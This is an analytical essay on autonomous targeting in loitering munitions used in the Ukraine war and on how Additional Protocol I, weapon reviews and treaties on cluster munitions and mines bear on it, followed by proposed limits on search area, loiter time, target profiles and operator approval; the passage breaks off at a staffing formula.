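A remotely flown drone is easiest to stop in the last moments of its attack, when it is low and close to enemy jammers. If the video freezes then, the pilot will probably miss. Lock-on solves this problem by letting the drone steer itself to a target the pilot has already chosen.

Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat experience for a Ukrainian regiment, told Business Insider in August 2026 that many Ukrainian drones have a "target lock". The operator marks the target for the camera, and the drone can keep following it after the link breaks, according to *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, a summary of the interview by the Ukrainian news agency УНІАН. The Hornet drone communicates by satellite, and its antenna may lose the signal in a steep dive even without jamming. HuffPost's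 *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, based on the same interview, describes a function that covers the last seconds of the flight.

Russia's Molniya drone shows how common lock-on has become. CSIS reports that all versions in mass production carry basic AI functions, and that Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 Lancets. Civilian engineers first built the Molniya in garages from foam and plywood, and early versions reportedly cost about 300 dollars, against some 50,000 for a Lancet. A fibre-optic cable between drone and pilot also defeats jamming, but it adds weight and shortens the range.

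The Molniya's software follows contrast and movement and does not classify objects. This makes it cheap and robust, but it presumably also cannot detect when the lock slips from a military lorry to the car beside it. With lock-on, a person still chooses the target but may lose the chance to call off the strike. This loss of control is small when it lasts a few seconds, comparable to firing a guided missile, but it grows if the operator marks the target from further away.

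When jamming reaches further from the target, the link may fail before an operator has found anything to mark, which creates pressure for more autonomy than lock-on provides. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes a drone that an operator guides to the target area. If contact breaks, the drone searches for the target and identifies it on its own. The same expert thinks it is too early to speak of fully autonomous weapons, and warns that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own might go wrong and endanger friendly troops or civilians.

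Yet the drone he describes would engage its target autonomously, even though a person flew it most of the way. People who deny that fully autonomous weapons exist may be using the phrase only for machines that run the whole mission. Zhluktenko's assurance that all systems now on the battlefield "largely" have a human in the loop is also compatible with some autonomous engagements.

Ukraine has claimed to have used something close to this function. In June 2025 it smuggled drones in lorries to positions near Russian air bases and reported hitting 41 aircraft. It said that when some drones lost their signal, artificial intelligence kept them on a planned route and their warheads activated automatically on detecting targets. This is the attacker's official account, and no flight records have been published. If it is accurate, the drones had a much easier task than a munition over a valley, because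 planners knew where the aircraft were parked and could expect little civilian traffic among them.

### The V2U

The strongest case for autonomous search and strike is the V2U, a Russian drone with a warhead of up to three kilograms. Ukrainian defence intelligence said in June 2025 that the drone's key feature was its ability to search for and select targets autonomously (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). At that time, an operator could still take manual control over a link that used a Ukrainian SIM card, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet.

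According to CSIS, V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems. Those recovered in October and November had a computer able to run recognition software, but no modem or other means of outside communication. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat".

The V2U's missing modem is better evidence than any brochure, because without a link nobody can approve, veto or recall an attack after launch. The missing modem alone doesn't show how the drone picks a target. A drone with no link could fly to coordinates entered beforehand, or use its computer mainly to navigate. The V2U does navigate by comparing its camera view with stored pictures of the terrain. But the recovered recognition software makes it more likely that the drone searches for targets itself, and CSIS's "likely" seems about right.

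CSIS supports its conclusion with an incident from May 2025. Seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled above it and then attacked. If they did this without an operator, it is the kind of harm that critics of these weapons fear. But the attack happened months before the modems disappeared, when an operator could still have flown at least some of the drones. The account doesn't establish who controlled them or how the software classified the vehicles.

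The V2U's target profile is uncertain too. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine's best weapons* describes a drone that searches for matches to stored images of tanks, rocket launchers, artillery and air defences. CSIS describes software that recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity. The two profiles would carry very different risks on a road with civilian traffic. Calibre Defence considers it quite feasible for such a drone to recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers. It adds that both armies move many of their troops in civilian vehicles, which a drone could hardly identify as military unless it saw uniformed soldiers getting in.

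CSIS mentions cameras and a laser altimeter in the V2U, the best-documented case of search and strike, but no infrared sensor. The V2U is therefore not a documented case of searching for targets by heat.

The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, holds by contrast that Russian and Ukrainian drones with machine learning still need an operator to identify the target and usually need some communication. This agrees with what operators say about lock-on and probably describes most drones in the war, but it is hard to reconcile with a strike drone that has no modem.

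### Other claims from Ukraine

Katola (August 2026) reported in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that Ukrainian investigators had found a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American company Nvidia, and unencrypted object-recognition software in the wreckage of a Russian drone. Because the software was unencrypted, investigators can study which objects it was meant to recognise. To show that the drone chose the three victims' position by itself, they would also need a record of the flight or proof that no operator could have communicated with the drone.

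The V2U carries the same computer. A Ukrainian officer says that a new version of the Shahed, a long-range attack drone, also carries it, and that this drone identifies targets and selects the most valuable one. Tom's Hardware reports his claims as allegations. The presence of the computer is not enough to confirm that the drone selects targets, because the computer could equally be used for navigation or lock-on. It indicates how much image processing the drone can do, but not what the Russian army allows the drone to do.

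A joint appeal by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots (Human Rights Watch, 2026) quotes an Amnesty official referring to growing reports that autonomous weapons "are already being tested, integrated, and deployed". The appeal names no weapon or strike, so it adds little to what is documented about autonomy in weapons now in use.

### Where the human role stays hidden

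Watts told the House of Lords committee that the operator's role in authorising a strike generally cannot be verified from open sources. That role cannot be established from outside for the Kargu-2 in Libya, the Harop in 2020 or the V2Us of May 2025. It also cannot be established for any weapon with both an operator mode and an autonomous mode, because the explosion looks the same in both.

Governments could disclose more without giving away much. Watts suggests following the example of a presentation the United States gave to the UN expert group about a gun system that protects American bases from rockets and mortar shells. The presentation explained which functions were automated and what the operators did. Bode and Watts also want states to describe the training that loitering-munition operators receive. Such accounts would still be official statements, and an enemy or a victim's family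 would have reason to doubt them.

A record of the commands that passed between the operator and the munition would be more convincing. If that record is stored only on the munition, a successful strike may well destroy it. Investigators learn most from munitions that crashed or that air defences brought down, and many of those had not yet attacked anything. A copy on the ground would survive, but the army whose conduct is in question would hold it.

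## What the law of war already requires

The law of war applies to a strike even if nobody outside the army can find out who chose the target. Suppose a commander wants to send one munition over the wooded valley from the earlier examples. It would search 10 square kilometres for up to two hours and strike without an operator, because jamming rules out a radio link. Scouts have just counted four tanks. The valley also has farms with about 20 civilian vehicles, and a road on which 30 vehicles an hour carry fleeing families.

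The main rules for this mission are in *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and covers wars between states. Russia, Ukraine, China, Britain and France have joined it. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan and Turkey have not, but they are still bound by customary law, which grows out of what states do because they believe the law requires it. According to an ICRC casebook, the rules on the conduct of hostilities exist in both the Protocol and customary law, which also covers civil wars.

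The ICRC position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) matches the Protocol's articles to numbered rules from the organisation's own study of customary law.

| Duty | Article of the Protocol | Customary rule in the ICRC's study |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only military objectives | 48, 52(2) | 7, 8 |
| Launch no indiscriminate attack | 51(4), 51(5)(a) | 11–13 |
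| Treat doubtful objects with caution | 52(3) | 10 |
| Cause no excessive civilian harm | 51(5)(b), 57(2)(a)(iii) | 14, 18 |
| Spare people who have surrendered | 41 | 47 |
| Verify the target | 57(2)(a)(i) | 16 |
| Choose weapons and methods that reduce harm | 57(2)(a)(ii) | 17 |
| Cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful | 57(2)(b) | 19 |

States can dispute whether a particular rule is customary law. At the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons in September 2026, Turkey pointed out that it is not a party to the Protocol. Turkey was ready to accept the text under discussion but not to acknowledge it as settled customary law, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

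### Tanks, ambulances and surrendering crews

Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if its destruction or capture offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

A tank meets the first condition by its nature, because it is a fighting vehicle regardless of where it is or who drives it. A farm lorry can meet it only by its location, purpose or use, for example while it carries shells. The ICRC warns that a weapon meant to strike utility trucks commandeered by soldiers would probably also strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. On the evacuees' road, that risk alone would rule out a target profile that includes lorries. Some weapons already in use have target profiles that cover more than tanks, and Bode and Watts note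 that the Lancet-3 can attack objects that may not be military by nature.

An abandoned tank keeps its military nature but may fail the second condition. If it ran out of fuel an hour ago, the enemy can refuel it, and destroying it offers a clear advantage. If its engine has burned out and the enemy cannot tow it away, a strike may achieve nothing. A commander who knows of two such wrecks beside a farm has a good reason to leave the farm out of the search area.

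Article 21 of Additional Protocol I protects medical vehicles, and Article 57 requires an attacker to verify that a target has no special protection. An armoured ambulance built on a troop carrier's hull is protected because it is used for medical work, even though troop carriers are military objectives by nature. Restricting a weapon's target profile to tanks, rather than armoured vehicles in general, would avoid most of the risk of attacking such ambulances.

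Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender, provided that they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. This protection covers a surrendering tank crew but not their tank. A strike on the empty tank may be lawful if the crew has walked away across a field, but a commander who knows that they are standing beside it with raised hands could hardly claim to be attacking only the tank. The proportionality rule gives the crew little protection, because the Protocol's wording covers only harm to civilians and civilian objects.

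In the valley, nobody would see the crew raise their hands. Article 41 covers people whom the attacker recognises, or "in the circumstances, should" recognise, as having surrendered. That wording leaves room for argument about a commander who had no video. A defence lawyer could argue that the commander could not have recognised a surrender, and a prosecutor could answer that the commander chose a weapon that made recognition impossible, in a place where crews were likely to give up.

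The ICRC argues that using large numbers of anti-personnel weapons that cannot recognise surrender may breach Article 40's ban on fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The argument is weaker for anti-vehicle munitions, because a crew can get away from its vehicle. Human observers can misjudge a surrender too, for example because France and Belgium treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to negotiate.

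### When nobody is sure how the enemy is using a vehicle

When there is doubt, Article 52(3) requires an attacker to presume that the enemy is not using an object that normally serves civilian purposes for military action. The article's examples are places of worship, houses and schools, but the list is not exhaustive, so a bus or a tractor should also qualify. The presumption does not cover tanks, which have no normal civilian purpose.

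A munition's software has no equivalent of this doubt, since it strikes on a reading just above the threshold as it would on a perfect match. The commander therefore has to deal with the doubt before launch, by choosing a target profile and search area for which a match leaves little doubt. That may be possible for tanks in the woods, but not for lorries on the road, which could be carrying soldiers or a family.

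States outside Additional Protocol I may have more latitude. The ICRC treats the presumption of civilian status as part of the Protocol, and describes a more general duty to assess whether there are enough indications to justify an attack. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the Protocol, so their commanders must treat a bus as civilian when its status is in doubt. A commander from a non-party state would have to weigh the indications, unless national rules are stricter. A hot engine and a box-shaped body would be poor grounds for an attack under either rule.

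### Civilians near a real tank

Proportionality is difficult to judge because the commander does not know which tank the munition will hit. Suppose three of the four tanks are deep in the woods, where a strike would harm no civilians. The fourth is next to a queue of cars, where a strike would kill about 12 civilians. If the munition is equally likely to hit any of the four, the average is about three civilian deaths.

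A commander who would accept three deaths for a tank, but not 12, might approve the mission based on that average. The ICRC's position would rule this out, because it requires every strike that may occur, anywhere in the area and at any time during the search, to be proportionate. That reading is more convincing for the valley because the commander can foresee the worst outcome and prevent it by excluding the road.

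The military advantage also varies. Destroying a tank that is about to cross a bridge may save a battalion, but destroying one that is withdrawing for repairs may gain little. Ten states, including Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, want to assess the advantage of an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for connected strikes, such as several munitions sent against radars to open the way for a larger air attack, but only if the whole is a finite event with defined limits. A commander who sent 20 munitions over 20 unrelated valleys could not use the advantage from 19 good strikes to justify excessive civilian harm in the other one.

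The proportionality rule weighs civilian harm that is incidental to an attack on a military objective. It is harder to apply when a munition mistakes a family's car for a tank, because the car itself is then the object of the strike. The rules on distinction and precautions fit that risk more naturally. Still, a commander who left the risk out of the proportionality assessment altogether would underestimate the civilian harm to expect from the launch.

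### Precautions before launch

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to take feasible precautions, meaning those that are practically possible given both humanitarian and military considerations. In the valley, the most obvious precaution is to exclude the road from the munition's search area.

Suppose the tanks have left unnoticed, and the munition examines each civilian vehicle once and mistakes 0.5% of them for tanks, as in the earlier examples. Over two hours it would examine 80 vehicles, 20 from the farms and 60 from the road, and the chance of a wrong strike would be about 33%. Shortening the search to half an hour would reduce this to 16%, and excluding the road would reduce it to 10%. If the scouts saw all four tanks in the woods, the army would lose very little by excluding the road. A commander who kept the road in the search area would struggle to show that they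 had taken all feasible precautions.

Choosing the weapon is also a precaution. If a supervised munition would work despite the jamming, the commander needs a good reason to send one that nobody can supervise. A reconnaissance flight just before launch may also be feasible. The ICRC says attackers must keep gathering information until launch and, where feasible, during the attack.

Article 57(2)(c) requires an effective warning before an attack that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit one. A detailed warning would also reach the tank crews, who would move. A general warning to keep away from military vehicles would reveal less about the attack.

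Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to choose the target that endangers civilians least when several offer a similar military advantage. This is a particular problem for a munition that searches for targets and attacks the first match, because it does not compare them. It may find a tank beside a farmhouse before it finds one in the woods. The commander can comply only by drawing the search area to exclude the tank beside the farmhouse.

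### Calling off the attack

Article 57(2)(b) requires the attacker to call off or pause an attack once it is clear that the target is civilian or specially protected, or that the strike is likely to cause excessive civilian harm. This duty extends beyond the commander who planned the mission. Suppose a patrol reports, 40 minutes after launch, that the tanks have gone and families have stopped to rest in the woods. The operator would have to recall the munition if it had a working link.

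Without a link to the munition, nobody can act on the patrol's report. The Protocol's wording on cancellation is unconditional, while the ICRC describes a duty to do everything feasible to cancel. Under the ICRC's version, a commander who cannot reach the munition does not break the rule at that moment. The question is then whether it was acceptable to launch a weapon that nobody could stop for two hours.

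The ICRC concludes from the duty to cancel an attack that instructions issued beforehand are not sufficient precautions on their own. A timer that disables a loitering munition after 30 minutes would limit how long a mistake could last, but it would not let operators act on a report, ten minutes into the flight, that the attack should be cancelled. An artillery crew cannot recall a shell either, but the shell lands within a minute or two, so the situation has much less time to change.

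### Does the attack begin at launch or at the strike?

The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". That definition fits an explosion better than a launch. Lawyers disagree about when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins, and about whether a weapon that can strike several times carries out one attack or many. A loitering munition strikes only once, so for the mission in the valley, the question of when the attack begins matters more.

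If the launch counts as the attack, the commander makes the legal judgement once, for the whole flight. This makes it clear who has to judge and when, but the army may treat what it knew at launch as good enough for the next two hours. In the earlier example of the tank column, the chance of hitting a civilian vehicle rose from 2.5% to 18% over two hours, mainly because the tanks left. To protect civilians in the second hour, the rule has to make the commander account for foreseeable changes.

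If the attack begins only when the munition finds a match, the judgement has to fit conditions in the valley at that moment. An operator who approves the strike can make that judgement, but in an unsupervised search nobody makes it. The search may therefore be unlawful because nobody verifies the target. Alternatively, the law may allow software to verify it, and some lawyers argue that Article 57 does not require a human judgement about each target. The ICRC replies that the article applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which it says means people. In its view, machines can carry out technical tasks but cannot determine whether an attack is lawful. States disagree widely on this.

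The ICRC's answer combines the two. It treats each time the weapon selects and strikes something as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. At launch, the commander must therefore judge every strike that might happen before the end of the second hour. The ICRC adds that this is possible only if strict constraints reduce the number of possible outcomes. In the valley, the commander knows that about 60 more vehicles will come along the road, so the judgement must include those families. The commander might not be able to foresee a convoy from a town that nobody expected to evacuate.

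This answer awkwardly stretches an "act of violence" over two hours in which nothing violent may happen, and it would count the flight as an attack even if the munition found no matching target. But it gives the duty to someone who can fulfil it, and the duty to cancel then applies throughout the flight.

A munition that begins to choose its own targets when its link fails is a harder case. The ICRC places activation at the point where the weapon no longer needs human intervention to select and strike a target. For this munition, that could be the moment its link is jammed, when no person is making a decision. The commander would therefore have to make the legal judgement before launch, assuming that the link will fail.

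### Does a wide search treat separate targets as one?

Article 51(5)(a) prohibits bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town, a village or a similar concentration of civilians as a single objective. The standard case is an army that shells a whole town because a few tanks are in different streets.

The article seems a weak basis for objecting to the mission in the valley, although the commander there also authorises force across an area containing four separate tanks. The munition explodes at one point and leaves the ground between the tanks untouched, so "bombardment" describes it poorly. Scattered farms are also probably not a concentration of civilians comparable to a village, although a road packed with evacuees might be. The article would be a better basis for objecting if the commander sent 20 munitions over a town to hit any tank they detected.

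A CCW treaty on mines contains nearly the same rule without the word "bombardment". Its drafters evidently thought the rule could also apply to weapons that wait for a vehicle. But the mine rule covers only places with a concentration of civilians.

Article 51(4) is a more serious obstacle to a wide search. It prohibits attacks that an army does not or cannot direct at a specific military objective. The ICRC applies this rule to a weapon set to strike a certain type of military vehicle, such as a troop carrier. The attack would be indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes, or did not know what else might trigger the weapon.

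Every sensor makes some errors, and neither the Protocol nor the ICRC's paper says how probable an error must be to count as expected. A 33% chance of a wrong strike over the road must surely count. A 1% chance over almost empty country probably should not, or armies could hardly use any weapon with a sensor. Between the two, the commander has to judge, and another commander may reasonably judge differently.

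### Weapon reviews

Commanders depend on an earlier legal check. Under Article 36 of the Protocol, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon or method of warfare must determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances".

To answer this for a loitering munition, reviewers have to consider both the weapon and how it will be used. The ICRC holds that armies must be able to use a weapon lawfully in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use, so someone has to define those circumstances. In the earlier illustration, the same munition had a 1% chance of a wrong strike in a six-minute search of 1 square kilometre and an 86% chance in a two-hour search of 100 square kilometres. A reviewer therefore needs to know the search area and duration as well as the error rate.

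The review therefore has to assume a maximum search area and flight time, a type of ground, and a level of civilian traffic. Its approval is of little use outside those conditions. A review that cleared the munition for half-hour searches of open desert would not help a commander who sends it over farms for two hours.

Reviewers also have to make assumptions about the software's settings. A munition may need an operator's approval when they examine it, but a later update could remove that step or add lorries to the target profile. The body and warhead would be unchanged, but the weapon would strike different things for different reasons. Article 36 covers new methods of warfare as well as new weapons, so it would be unwise to treat such an update as routine maintenance. The ICRC is especially concerned about software that keeps changing after an attack begins, because it may then behave in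 ways the user did not foresee.

The article does not require states to publish their reviews, so outsiders rarely know what the reviewers assumed. It also binds only parties to the Protocol. Turkey said at the Geneva talks that each state should carry out reviews according to its own obligations. Even a thorough review does not make a particular launch lawful, because an army can use a lawful weapon indiscriminately.

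### Who answers for a false match

If the munition hits a car full of evacuees, the state may have to pay compensation under Article 91 of the Protocol, which makes it responsible for what members of its armed forces do. Compensation requires a breach of the rules, but not proof of an individual's guilt. A false match is not always a breach, because people who took all feasible precautions can still make an honest mistake.

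Convicting the commander of a crime would be much harder. The grave breaches listed in Article 85, which states must prosecute, include wilfully attacking civilians and wilfully launching an indiscriminate attack knowing it will cause excessive civilian harm. The CCW's mine rules similarly require penalties for people who "wilfully kill or cause serious injury to civilians".

A prosecutor would therefore have to prove what the commander intended and knew. A commander who accepts a 33% chance of a wrong strike does not know that one will happen, and lawyers disagree about whether knowingly taking such a risk counts as acting wilfully. The best evidence would be the scouts' report, the traffic estimate, the limits set by the weapon review, and the order that defined the search area. The case would be much stronger against a commander who had read a review prohibiting searches near busy roads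 than against one whose map was out of date.

An operator may be guilty if they approved a strike on a vehicle that was obviously a bus or deliberately ignored an order to recall the munition. In the valley, there is no operator after launch who could be held responsible.

Under Article 86, superiors who fail to stop breaches by their subordinates may be responsible if they knew of the breaches or had information from which they should have concluded that breaches were happening. The rule could apply to a general who learns that several commanders are unlawfully sending munitions over the evacuees' road and does nothing. It does not apply to the munition itself, because a weapon is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime.

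Engineers and reviewers are further from the strike. Even if they concealed test results, a prosecutor would have to connect that decision, perhaps made years earlier, to the strike on this car and prove that they had the required knowledge.

An autonomous munition may kill a family without anyone having committed a crime, as may a shell that falls short. But with the autonomous munition, the commander can blame the published error rate, and the engineers can say that nobody tested the weapon over that kind of road. The ICRC insists that the people who plan, decide on and carry out an attack remain accountable for judging whether it is lawful. A court could enforce this more easily if the commander had to record before launch the area, duration and level of risk they had accepted.

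### The exception for some sensor-fused munitions

States adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin on 30 May 2008. It bans munitions that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. Article 2(2)(c), reproduced in the UK Government's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2010), exempts a munition that meets all five of these conditions:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
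- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object;
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each has an electronic feature that deactivates it, for example when a battery runs out.

The CBU-105 releases 40 warheads, so it fails the first condition for the exemption and is illegal for the convention's members. A shell with two heavier warheads can qualify. The United States, Russia, Ukraine and Israel have not joined the convention.

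The states that wrote the convention did not object in principle to a warhead that finds a vehicle on its own, which offers some encouragement to supporters of autonomous munitions. They treated the ability to engage a single object as one of the features that help avoid indiscriminate effects over an area.

But the exemption only takes certain weapons out of a ban on cluster munitions. Their use must still comply with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. The exemption also sets no limit on search area or loiter time. Its drafters had little reason to set one, because sensor-fused warheads search a small patch of ground for seconds. The exemption therefore provides no support for a two-hour search of a valley. A warhead can also qualify even if it engages the wrong object, because the condition on engaging targets concerns what the warhead's designers intended.

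An ordinary loitering munition with one warhead releases no submunitions, so the ban does not cover it. A larger munition that released a dozen small loitering munitions, each under 20 kilograms, could well fall within the definition, and it would carry too many to qualify for the exemption.

### Anti-vehicle mines delivered from a distance

Aircraft and artillery can scatter anti-vehicle mines over ground that no soldier has visited. Like an autonomous munition, such a mine reacts to a vehicle that nobody has selected as a target. The Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD, 2016) notes that the targets of anti-vehicle mines are usually tanks and armoured personnel carriers, but also include trucks and lighter vehicles.

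The rules are in *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996*, part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states also discuss autonomous weapons. The United States ratified the amended protocol on 24 May 1999, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Ottawa Mine Ban Convention*.

Article 6(3) prohibits using these anti-vehicle mines unless, "to the extent feasible", they have a mechanism that destroys or neutralises them and a backup feature that deactivates them once they no longer serve their military purpose. The army must warn civilians if circumstances permit. It must also record the estimated area, the number and type of mines, when it laid them and when they will destroy themselves.

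The words "to the extent feasible" weaken the rule considerably. According to a U.S. Senate report, the American president had intended to negotiate a requirement for self-destruct devices in all remotely delivered mines. The final text is stricter for anti-personnel mines, of which no more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. It sets no such limits for anti-vehicle mines.

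The protocol does not apply to a loitering munition, because it defines a mine as a munition placed on, under or near the ground or another surface. But it shows that states have been willing to attach conditions to weapons that react to vehicles without a person's approval, including one that ties how long the weapon stays active to its purpose. In the valley, the same principle would require the munition to stop searching once the tanks could no longer be there, even if it had fuel for another hour.

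The protocol also defines indiscriminate use as a kind of "placement". The legal test therefore applies when soldiers lay the mine, even if a vehicle does not set it off until weeks later. The ICRC relies on this to argue that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins at activation. The comparison helps, but a treaty's rule for mines cannot settle what "attack" means for every other weapon.

The two weapons also endanger people differently. A mine stays in one place, so an army can fence it off and drivers who know about it can take another road, but it may remain dangerous for months. A loitering munition is usually gone within hours, but while it is flying, it can reach people on any road in the search area, and fences or warning signs cannot keep them away from it.

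## Limits on place, time, targets and number of strikes

The rules on mines tie a weapon's active life to its military purpose, and several proposals would limit autonomous loitering munitions in a similar way. Armies would set in advance where a munition may search, for how long and for which objects, and how many strikes are allowed. The law of war requires such limits only indirectly, through the commander's duties. In practice, national policy, engineers and mission orders set them.

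### From a phrase to a list of limits

The proposals came from the phrase "meaningful human control". In 2016 Article 36 listed what such control should include: predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgement with a chance to intervene, and accountability. It conceded that this list did not settle how much control is enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, observed that the phrase's ambiguity had made it easier for states to talk to each other. They set out to define the phrase more precisely.

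Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, came closer to guidance a staff officer could use. Their study, a joint project of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, drew on a June 2019 workshop that included invented missions on land, at sea and in the air. They sort possible controls into limits on the weapon's settings, limits on its surroundings, and controls that people exercise while it operates. They say the user should have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in the place of use. The exercise suggested that no single combination of controls suits every situation. They also argue that care during design and testing can't replace judgement about the particular attack.

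In May 2021 the ICRC recommended that states adopt binding versions of many of these controls. It recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people, as its *Autonomous weapons* explains, and regulating any it did not ban. An anti-vehicle munition would be regulated rather than banned if its effects were predictable enough. States would limit its targets, for example to objects that are military by nature, and the duration, area and scale of its use. They would also limit where it could be used, for example to places without civilians, and require human supervision so that operators could intervene and deactivate it in time. Neither the study nor the recommendations set numerical limits on area or duration.

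Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* linked the ICRC's recommendations to the UN panel's report on Libya, which it took as a clear sign that such weapons were coming into use without specific international constraints. The evidence about the Kargu-2 is too thin to support the claim that they were coming into use. The claim about constraints was correct, since no treaty limited how widely or how long such a weapon could search.

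The following table shows who would normally set each limit and what investigators would need in order to check it after a strike.

| Limit | Who sets it | What investigators would need |
|---|---|---|
| Search area | Commander, within the weapon's range | The boundary in the mission file, the flight path and the place of the strike |
| Loiter time | Commander, within the weapon's endurance | The times of launch, start of search and strike |
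| Target types | Engineers write the profiles, the staff choose one | A preserved copy of the profile and the software |
| Absence of civilians | Commander, with any troops on the ground | Aerial pictures, traffic counts and warnings from before the launch |
| Number of strikes | Commander, mainly through the number of munitions | Stock records and a count of impacts |
| Operator approval | Army policy or the commander | The picture the operator saw and the time of each answer |
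| Renewed authorisation | Army policy sets the interval, the commander renews | Each renewal and the information behind it |
| Self-destruction or deactivation | Engineers build it, the staff set the trigger | Test results and a count of munitions that failed to explode |

### Search area and loiter time

A limit on the search area restricts where the weapon can strike. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that planners may also be able to mark places inside the boundary that it must not strike, such as schools, hospitals and areas where civilians are likely to be. This list depends on the last survey, so it will not include a makeshift clinic that opened afterwards.

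The boundary can fail if the munition's navigation drifts. Suppose jamming shifts its estimated position by 500 metres. If the authorised search area is a square of 10 square kilometres, the munition could strike anywhere in a 500-metre strip around it. That strip measures about 7 square kilometres, more than two-thirds of the authorised area. Around a square of 100 square kilometres, the strip measures about 21 square kilometres, or a fifth of the authorised area. A commander who draws a small area to spare a village therefore has to leave a margin, which is larger relative to a small area than to a large one.

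Limiting the munition to a small area makes it easier for targets to escape. A tank driving at 20 kilometres an hour can cross the smaller square in under ten minutes, and the munition is not allowed to follow it out.

Limiting the loiter time restricts how old the commander's information can become before a strike, but the effect depends on when the clock starts. If it starts at launch, a headwind may use up most of the time meant for searching. If it starts on arrival, a headwind delays the whole search, so the commander's information is older than planned throughout. An order should therefore set a latest time for the strike as well as a length for the search.

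A 30-minute timer also keeps the search going after the tanks have left, and ends it even if they are just coming into view. An army that cannot recover the munition then loses it without hitting a target. Boulanin and colleagues still want strict time limits, because soldiers may surrender or civilians may arrive while the weapon operates. For systems that run for long periods, they would add narrower target profiles, smaller areas, fail-safe mechanisms and more control over the surroundings.

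### Target types and the absence of civilians

Restricting a munition to tanks removes most of the dispute about whether a matching object is military. Boulanin and colleagues are less concerned about weapons limited to typical military objects than about weapons that attack a wider range of vehicles. But they do not consider a target profile sufficient by itself, because an object's legal protection can change quickly while its technical characteristics stay the same. If a profile covers vehicles that civilians also use, the army would have to keep every civilian vehicle of that type out of the area.

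A tank-only profile also rules out strikes on the enemy's supply lorries, and on some days stopping ammunition deliveries matters more than stopping tanks. Staff under pressure may then choose a broader profile from the list. Investigators could detect the change only if the army had kept the exact profile and software used that day, since a later update might overwrite both.

Controls on a weapon's surroundings are most effective where few people go. Work's CNAS paper describes the CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine from 1979 that released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. It ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were. He rates the risk of an unintended attack as extremely low, which seems right.

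At sea and in the air, armed forces can also declare an exclusion zone. On land they can put up barriers and signs or broadcast warnings, as Boulanin and colleagues note. These measures need troops on the spot or a population that can hear the warning and leave. A commander searching for enemy tanks usually has neither, because the tanks are on ground the enemy holds. In the earlier examples, the commander can photograph the valley but cannot fence it off. Where people cannot control the surroundings, Boulanin and colleagues propose tightening the weapon's settings and strengthening supervision.

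Requiring that no civilians be present is the most demanding limit on the ICRC's list. It would also exclude most of the land over which tanks fight, including the valley with its 20 farm vehicles. An army that accepted it would have to specify how recent its images of the area must be, and whether a lorry parked just outside the boundary counts as a civilian presence.

### Number of strikes

A single loitering munition strikes once, so a limit on the number of strikes matters when a commander sends several. The limit reduces how much harm a bad profile or a wrong report can do, but it does not make a first strike on a civilian vehicle less likely. Suppose enough munitions fly over the 100 square kilometres of the earlier two-hour mission to strike every vehicle that the software mistakes for a tank. They would hit two civilian vehicles on average. If the commander allows only one strike,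 the average falls to 0.86, but the chance of hitting at least one civilian vehicle is still 86%.

A limit of one strike also lets the commander find out what the munition hit before sending another. This would help if the software kept making the same mistake, for example in rain. To apply the limit to a group already in the air, the other munitions must receive a signal that the first has struck. Otherwise the commander has to launch them one at a time, and a column of ten tanks will have moved on long before the tenth launch.

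Two commanders can each stay within their own limit on loitering munitions but together send twice the intended number over the same area, so someone above them in the chain of command has to track the total.

### Operator approval and renewed authorisation

Approval controls the individual strike, but poor pictures, haste and broken links undermine it, as discussed under supervision. If the operator merely rubber-stamps the machine's choice, Boulanin and colleagues regard the weapon as an autonomous one "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one. An army could check its own records for this, since operators who answer nearly every request within two seconds, at any hour, are probably not examining the pictures.

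Approval also takes people. The study cites a formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of humans needed to operate robots safely:

N(h) = N(v) + N(p) + 1

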